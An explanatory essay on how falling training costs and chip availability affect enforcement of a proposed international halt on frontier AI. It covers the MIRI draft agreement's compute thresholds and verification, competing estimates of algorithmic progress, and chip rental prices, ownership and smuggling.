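# Falling costs of frontier AI and the number of actors a halt must bind

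## What a halt on frontier AI is, and how cost decides whom it must bind

A halt on frontier AI is a binding stop on training AI systems more capable than an agreed level, and it applies to everyone who could train one. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones that outsiders know about. Supporters mostly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because its makers might be unable to control it. No such halt is in force, but several groups have proposed one, and at least one has written the legal text.

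A halt has to hold everywhere, since a single developer who continues can still cross the agreed level. How hard that is depends largely on what it costs to build a system beyond the frontier. If it costs billions of dollars, a few governments can watch everyone who might build one, but if the cost falls to a few thousand dollars, they would have to watch millions of people.

### Training compute, and why proposals limit it

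Today's leading AI systems, or models, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training means feeding data through the network and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. It begins with pre-training, a long run on huge general datasets. Post-training follows, usually in shorter runs that fit the model to particular tasks or kinds of behaviour. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. A frontier training run occupies thousands of specialised chips, often for months, but anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the finished model on far less hardware.

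All of this is arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same capacity.

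A law against dangerous AI would ideally limit what a system can do, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) states a preference for this approach. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so a limit on capability might catch a dangerous system only once it existed. Developers do know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it.

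Compute also leaves physical traces. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), recommend tracking chips through this narrow supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They consider the size of a pre-training run only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they expect that rules may later have to cover post-training or inference as well. Two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in ability if one developer has better methods.

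### The draft agreement of November 2025

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, wrote the draft. It would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run it, and sort training runs by size.

The draft lets anyone train a model below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, submit all the training code and give officials supervised access to the data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing before training starts, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can examine the model partway through and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training, though the technical body may grant exceptions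 for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The draft sets a separate limit for existing models, banning further training beyond 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can now stop people using those copies, but they think it is feasible to stop large modifications.

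These limits were low even when they were set. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. The margin was deliberate, partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and partly because methods keep improving. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same thresholds and explains that they should leave most household and personal computing unaffected.

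The rules on hardware exist to make the rules on training enforceable. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips in different buildings count as one set if they work together or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. In 2025 a set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals owned one.

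Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training thresholds. They assume that training uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and that each chip runs at half its theoretical maximum. On these assumptions, the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations unnoticed in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a banned run.

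Detection is the weak point. The authors expect inspectors to find a site with 100,000 chips easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult to find. The legal threshold is therefore well below the size at which they are confident of detecting a site, and they say enforcing it is likely to be challenging.

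Member states would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters and move them into declared sites. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to its destination, and the coalition would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that nobody was training a banned model. The draft also restricts research that would make training cheaper. If a state or group goes ahead anyway, whether or not it joined the agreement, the draft provides for sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

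### What a training run costs

How many actors such an agreement has to watch depends on the price of reaching a given capability, and that price changes over time. A simple formula captures the main forces:

C(t) = (F / g^t) × (p / h^t)

Here C(t) is the cost of training a model with a fixed level of capability t years from now. F is the training compute this level requires today, and p is today's price for one operation. The factor g is the yearly gain from better algorithms, so if g is 3, the same capability needs a third as much compute as it did the year before. The factor h is the yearly gain from cheaper hardware. An actor can train such a model once its budget exceeds C(t), if it also has the chips and skills.

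The price p follows from the cost of renting a chip. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so it is reasonable to assume they run at 40% of their theoretical maximum. At that rate, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, costs about $1.4 million.

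Two dollars an hour is now too low a price for renting an H100. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The latest figure, for 28 November, is $2.95, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These series measure different things and don't form a single trend, but every figure from March 2026 onward is above $2.

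| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and approval begin | 7,000 | $14,000 | $21,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for further training of older models | 70,000 | $140,000 | $207,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for all training | 700,000 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Banned | 70 million | $140 million | $207 million |

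When demand outruns supply, the price of computing can rise even as engineers design better chips, so h can drop below 1 for a while. The H100, by now an old chip, became more expensive to rent during 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand rental capacity for every type of chip had sold out in early 2026, so a buyer with enough money could still fail to find the hardware. Finishing a 10^26 run in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s working without a break. A 10^24 run in the same time takes about 325, fewer than the 1,000 at which Scher and colleagues begin to doubt that inspectors would find the site.

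These sums cover only the final training run. They leave out failed runs, the many smaller experiments used to choose a design, staff salaries, and data. A developer attempting something new has to pay for all of these, but one who copies a published method can skip much of the experimenting. The cost of the final run is therefore a better guide to the cost of copying a method than to the cost of developing a new one.

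The formula also implies that an actor with budget B can afford a capability that costs C today after ln(C/B) / ln(gh) years. This wait depends heavily on the value of g. An actor with $2 million who wants what a $207 million run buys now would wait a little over four years if costs fall threefold a year, which is the rate Scher and colleagues assume for algorithmic progress alone. If costs fall tenfold a year, the wait is two years.

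Algorithmic progress also weakens a threshold written in FLOP. With g at 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP will in about four years produce what takes 10^26 today, and the ceiling will permit models it was meant to forbid. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days where delay would be a security risk. After that, the change needs the approval of the United States and China. Falling costs also let the richest developers get more from the same budget, so the frontier advances unless something stops it.

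### Whom a halt might have to reach

Pushing the frontier means building AI more capable than any that exists. It takes the largest budgets, the most chips, and people who know how to do it. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that the group critical to frontier work is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. If governments set the agreed level at the present frontier, only developers with these resources could break the halt on the day it begins.

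Other developers cannot lead but can match today's frontier later, when the cost falls within their budgets. A halt that left them out would hold only until they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. It could then go past the old frontier. The cost formula describes this group most directly, and the group grows every year that g × h exceeds 1.

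By far the largest group of people can only run models that someone else has trained, which is cheap. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by a firm that tracks computing prices, puts the cost of running a downloadable model on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (word fragments) if the chips are never idle. The MIRI draft would mostly let these users keep running existing models, on the assumption that those models are safe to run. MIRI concedes that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 it thought existing models did not obviously pose that problem, but models have advanced a long way since.

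The line between running a model and developing one is also blurry. Someone who downloads a strong model and spends $200,000 on further training is doing more than running it, and 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for older models, costs about that much.

This leaves the questions of how quickly more actors are becoming able to push the frontier or match it later, and whether their growing number at some point makes a halt impossible to enforce.

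## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

The factor g in the cost formula is a catch-up efficiency gain, which the MIRI draft puts at 3. Estimates published since 2024 range from under 2 to about 60, partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities.

The catch-up gain is the reduction in compute needed to match a capability that a developer has already reached. If one company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another gets the same results with 10^24, the catch-up gain for that year is tenfold. Anyone with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute can measure it.

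The other quantity is the gain that better methods bring to frontier developers, who have the most compute. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute this year's best model would have needed with last year's methods. Nobody trains the model that way, because it would cost several times as much as the real run, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

The two gains can differ a lot. Unlike the leader, a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how someone reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs (distillation). A technique that lets a small model match an older, larger one may also be useless in a model bigger than any before it.

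Catch-up matters more under a halt, because the frontier stays still and everyone below it needs only a known capability at a price they can afford. If hardware prices stay the same, raising g, the factor by which the computing needed falls each year, from 3 to 20 cuts the wait for an actor with a hundredth of the money needed from four years to about a year and a half.

### Estimates from statistical models

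The figure of 3 goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, looking only at pre-training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

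Their formula assumed that methods improve steadily with time and that all developers have equally good methods at any moment. Ho now calls the second assumption clearly false. Ho's essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026), reports a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 from updated data. It also cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The data stop in 2023, before reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

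Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Models now master a new benchmark within a year or two, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the model's score from the gap between them. The paper fits these numbers to 1,324 scores, without using information about dates or compute.

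They then related a model's ability A to its training compute F:

A = k ln(F) + b

Here k is the ability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in size but were trained the same way, and they had three such families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their day, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

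The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The computing needed falls by a factor of 4 a year based on the Llama 2 family alone and by a factor of 20 based on the Llama 3.1 family, and the full range is 1 to 50. The estimate also mostly reflects progress at the frontier, because it follows the most capable models and leaves out distilled ones. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods, the central estimate rose to a factor of 9 a year.

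In an appendix, the researchers used a simpler method, tracking how much compute it took to reach each capability level over time. The compute needed fell by a median factor of about 10 a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400. They trusted this check less than their main estimate because each trend was based on so few models, but it measures catch-up directly.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

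Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, thinks the direct method is better for catch-up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives his result, that the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025.

Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher started with the first model to reach it and added a later model only if it reached that level with less compute than every model before it. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly fall.

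At level 20, eight record-setting models released between March 2023 and July 2025 imply that the computing needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. At level 30, five models give a factor of 17. At level 45, six models all released within seven months give almost 30,000, which can't be a real rate of progress. The median across levels is 16. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, choosing the weights by personal judgement, and got 57, rounded to 60. Without level 45, the same weights give about 25.

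Scher's overall view is more cautious than the title. For the year ahead, Scher expected a gain of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for any one word. It took about a tenth of the training compute, or 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, a developer should have been able to match the older model with that much compute after 7.1 months. The newer model, released after 7.5 months, had already surpassed it. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to a fall of about 40 times a year.

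Scher picked this pair partly because both models were among the most efficient of their time, so the comparison shows what a skilled developer achieved rather than what a typical one would. The newer model also won in reasoning mode, where it writes far more text per answer and costs more to run than the older model, despite being smaller. Reasoning mode doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the two models were also very close before post-training, on a different set of benchmarks.

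### Objections to the fast estimates

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, disputed the result in an exchange with Scher. Shah first suspected that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving it. If a company uses far more compute than it needs to reach a capability level, the next company to reach that level will look very efficient. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but noted that the weighted figure had changed considerably.

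Benchmarks may overstate how capable newer models are. Developers sometimes train specifically to do well on a popular benchmark, and over time its questions leak into training data. A later, smaller model can then match an older one's score without being as useful. Scher agreed that both were real limitations, and nobody has a good estimate of how large either effect is.

They disagreed more about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute used to be a fair measure of a capability's cost, but that reasoning moves part of that cost from training to running. Scher counted reasoning as a real improvement in method and argued that running costs are too small to stop a malicious user, citing a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. Shah replied that the cost does matter for ordinary economic work. For a halt, both are partly right, because a single dangerous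 task may be cheap to run, but an actor who wants to replace thousands of researchers with a model has to pay for every hour of its work.

*The Price of Progress (2025)* tracks how the price of running a model to reach a fixed score has fallen. It uses open models to limit the effect of competition and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. Running and training are different costs, but Scher took this as a modest reason to lower the training estimate.

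Missing data could make the estimates too high or too low. Many closed models are absent because their developers rarely publish training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and if it used less compute, the line at that level should start lower and fall more gently. Shah expected the gaps to make the estimates too low on the whole, because efficient closed models are missing.

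Shah's broadest complaint was that the method's results vary wildly with choices that shouldn't matter. Using only the firmest compute estimates, the method gives a yearly factor of 1.15 at one capability level and 19,400 at another. Scher conceded that no particular number deserved much confidence, but noted that most are well above 3. Shah agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up, and the two then made similar forecasts.

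### The forecasts for September 2026

Both forecasts start from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on the index in Scher's data. The forecasts predict the least compute needed to train a model scoring 65 one year later.

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
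|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 times (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 times (4 to 63) |

At $2.95 per H100-hour, the final training run for the DeepSeek model would cost about $7.9 million. Matching its capability would cost roughly $390,000 using Scher's central figure and $620,000 using Shah's. Either run would fall under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, whereas the original used almost four times that amount.

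The deadline has passed, but the index that was supposed to settle the matter has changed greatly. Version 4.0 made the tests much harder. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 50 or below on it, compared with 73 before. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps with tools. On 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline, it dropped a science benchmark that models had mastered. The index is now at version 5.0.1 and has nine parts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

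DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score has fallen with each revision of the scale, though the model itself has not changed. Design for Online's *DeepSeek: DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* lists a score of 32.9, and LLMBase lists 25.4. Looking for a small model that scores 65 on the new scale would therefore make progress seem far slower than it was.

Even the starting figure looks wrong. LLMBase lists ten component scores for the model, and their plain average is 57, not Scher's 65.9. His figure may have belonged to another version of the model, or some component scores may have changed later. Either way, a model scoring 65 on the old index would have been better than the one the forecasters meant to match.

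A fair test would score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and its smaller rivals on the same version of the index, then find which of the rivals that match its score used the least training compute. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* collects these scores for open models. But the index doesn't cover training compute, so someone must estimate it separately for each candidate before either forecast can be judged right or wrong.

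Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* reports that the model ranked 10th of 142 on Epoch's index at its release and has since slipped to 100th of 242. Some of the models now above it surely took more compute, so the ranking can't separate a fall in the compute needed for a given capability from an increase in the compute used.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

An improvement may also help a large developer more than a small one, which an average rate would hide. The formula in the *Rosetta Stone* paper assumes this doesn't happen, because it keeps k constant. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test whether it does.

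Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods. They mainly compared the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and underlies today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They then extrapolated these results to the compute of a typical large training run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that the original Transformer had a 352-fold advantage at that scale.

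Most other improvements behaved differently. A set of later refinements to the Transformer gave a small gain that stayed about the same at every size tested. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data (Chinchilla scaling) gave a gain of 3.7 times at the 2023 budget. Together, the improvements they examined account for a gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The 2024 study had found a gain of 22,000 times. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware.

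Measured progress can therefore continue even when nobody is inventing anything. If everyone had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only trained bigger ones, each year's models would have beaten a same-sized LSTM by a wider margin, and a study using the LSTM as its baseline would have shown fast algorithmic progress. But a small developer with a fixed budget would have gained only once, from switching to the Transformer in 2017.

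*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates this effect using an earlier and higher set of Gundlach's figures. With compute rising as it did historically, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, and nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than the MIRI draft assumed.

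I would be natural to infer that small actors pose little problem, but "small" here means very small.

A run of 10^18 FLOP costs a couple of dollars, but the developers most likely to challenge a halt would train with 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. At that size, the Transformer already gives them most of its advantage. A future improvement that helps only above, say, 10^25 FLOP would advance the frontier without helping these developers.

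There is also little evidence from frontier-scale models. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated their results across several orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on training data or post-training.

Better training data may well favour small developers, because anyone can download public datasets. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (Patel and Han, 2026) pairs public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to absorb poor data.

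Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), crediting core algorithms other than the Transformer with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Byrnes' test case is nanochat, a small public project that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes tentatively attributes that 600-fold fall to better data (a factor of 8), cheaper hardware (6), better learning algorithms (5) and tuning for particular hardware (2.5).

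### Estimates from 2026

The largest new dataset supports the split between leaders and followers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Methods shared across the field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

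The fall was much steeper below the frontier. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score dropped 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. If this took about two years, the yearly factors are 7 and 90. But Mertens and colleagues also found that a single company's models can differ 40-fold in efficiency, even after allowing for release date. A trend line through the models that needed the least compute at each level is therefore based on lucky or highly specialised cases, and overstates what an average follower can do.

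One result is hard to reconcile with any estimate of a fast fall. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models still described the newer ones, with an error below 2%. On those tasks, the best score attainable with a fixed amount of compute seems to have risen little. It kept rising only in mathematics, which suggests that g depends heavily on the capability.

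Broader reviews give estimates in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate is meant to include post-training, which most published estimates leave out. Ho describes the underlying evidence as shoddy.

AI systems now do some of this research themselves, which could make computing needs fall faster. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for signs of acceleration in public records such as contests to train small models faster. As of August 2026 it had found no clear acceleration, which it considered puzzling given how well AI does on individual optimisation problems. Such records don't cover work inside the leading companies.

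The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a follower has to wait:

| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, very small runs | 1.57 | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected improvements, pre-training, to 2023 | 2.1 | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Most capable models | 6 | 2.6 years |
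| Ho, Epoch AI essay | All training, best guess | 10 | 2 years |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16 | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level | 57 | 1.1 years |

The lowest estimates leave out post-training and distillation, which a developer trying to catch up would use. The highest estimates depend on a few exceptional models and on benchmarks that developers have learned to target. For a competent company trying to match a capability that is a year or two old, a factor of around 10 is more plausible than the 3 in the MIRI draft, though 3 is still possible, particularly for abilities that benchmarks measure badly.

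## Cheaper chips, wider chip ownership and training across scattered sites

Better methods account for most of the fall in the cost of a given capability, but chips also matter to a halt. Their price is the other falling term in the cost formula, and their number determines how much training could happen out of monitors' sight.

### How much computing a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power bought by an average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch added up the performance of 24 kinds of chip sold in each quarter and divided the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. *Performance per Dollar Improves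 Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) found a slower rate, but it predates most of this faster growth.

A chip's advertised speed also depends on how precise its arithmetic is, because a chip can do more calculations per second when each number is stored in fewer bits. Manufacturers have added 8-bit and then 4-bit formats, so part of the growth in advertised speed comes from lower precision. Epoch AI removes most of this effect by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it uses per number.

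The correction is large for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that costs about $40,000. The table compares the B300 with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Basis of comparison | B300's speed relative to an H100 | Speed per dollar relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at 4 bits, H100 at 16 bits | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| The same speeds, multiplied by the number of bits | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Both at 8 bits | 2.5 | 1.6 |

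Shorter numbers save computing time if a model trains equally well with them, and the MIRI draft already assumes 8-bit training. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, and going from 8 to 4 may double it again, but after that there are few bits left to drop. Improvements in the hardware itself have gone on for longer. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision rose by 36% a year.

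The largest companies also get the best prices. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but only at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay much more.

In the cost formula, a 49% yearly improvement means h is 1.49. If g is 10, this cuts the wait for an actor with a hundredth of the money it needs from 2 years to 1.7. If g is 3, it cuts the wait from 4.2 years to 3.1. Cheaper chips therefore matter most if algorithmic progress is slow.

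### Why rents rose anyway

These are purchase prices, but many smaller developers rent. In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, and Nvidia's newer B200 for $6.75, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it cost $2.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. Switching to the B200 therefore saved renters 18%, but they still paid far more than the $1.70 an hour of a one-year H100 contract in October 2025. Hourly rates and yearly contracts aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the difference in contract length to explain all of it.

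Companies that could not get enough new chips had fallen back on old ones. SemiAnalysis attributed the rush to demand for Anthropic's models, as well as to open models and newly funded AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue had nearly tripled in a quarter to over $25 billion. The shortage may now be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that built up within weeks.

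Chip scarcity helps a halt a little by delaying actors who have to rent chips, but it doesn't slow a company or state that already owns them.

### Why the number of unmonitored chips matters more than the share

Most AI computing sits in a small number of large data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that even if governments can easily track a large share of all chips, the remainder may be enough for a large unmonitored training run. A banned run needs a certain amount of computing, however small a fraction of the world's total that is.

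Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If monitors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is more than the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Reaching the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take 325 H100s, or 0.0014% of Nvidia's output for the year.

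That assumes the missing chips can all work on one model, which is hard if they are scattered. Still, a monitoring system that loses track of one chip in a hundred would look excellent by most standards but could fail completely at this task.

### Who holds the chips, and how fast the rest are growing

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By that measure, ownership is becoming more concentrated.

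But the total is growing so fast that everyone else's holdings are growing too. Installed capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If total capacity grew at that rate over the 21 months in which the five companies' share rose, the capacity held by everyone else grew more than sixfold, or by a factor of about 2.9 a year, even though its share of the total fell from 37% to 29%.

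"Everyone else" includes some very large owners, such as Huawei and SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data centre. The published shares don't separate a firm with 50,000 chips from one with 50, so small owners' holdings could be growing faster or slower than the category as a whole.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, somewhat slower than during a surge in 2023, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Part of the increase comes from higher spending on AI chips, which Epoch AI's data put at about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up from $39 billion a year earlier.

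The big cloud companies rent much of their hardware to others, so a few companies could help enforce a halt by monitoring many users. But Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and the owners of the many suitable chips now doing other work could redirect them to it, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Poleg sorts models by the country of the organisation that made them, so the figures don't show where the chips are.

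### Smuggled chips and smuggled memory

Smuggling matters more to a halt than its volume suggests, because smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing unless sellers have to identify their customers.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use smuggled memory, which Chinese firms need to build their own chips, to make about 80,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Each has roughly half the speed of an H100, so together they equal about 40,000 H100s. In theory, that is more than the 32,500 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Another 430,000 older Ascend chips depend on a mix of memory that Huawei stockpiled before American export controls took effect and memory smuggled in 2025. These figures exclude smuggled Nvidia chips.

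Legal sales could move far more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output for the year. Legal exports do at least leave a paper trail that an inspector could follow later.

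Governments might also hide their own chips. Barnett warns that a state expecting a halt could stockpile hardware beforehand and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even a state that had counted its chips honestly would then struggle to prove its count to a rival.

### The narrow points in chip production

Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because production depends on a few suppliers at three points.

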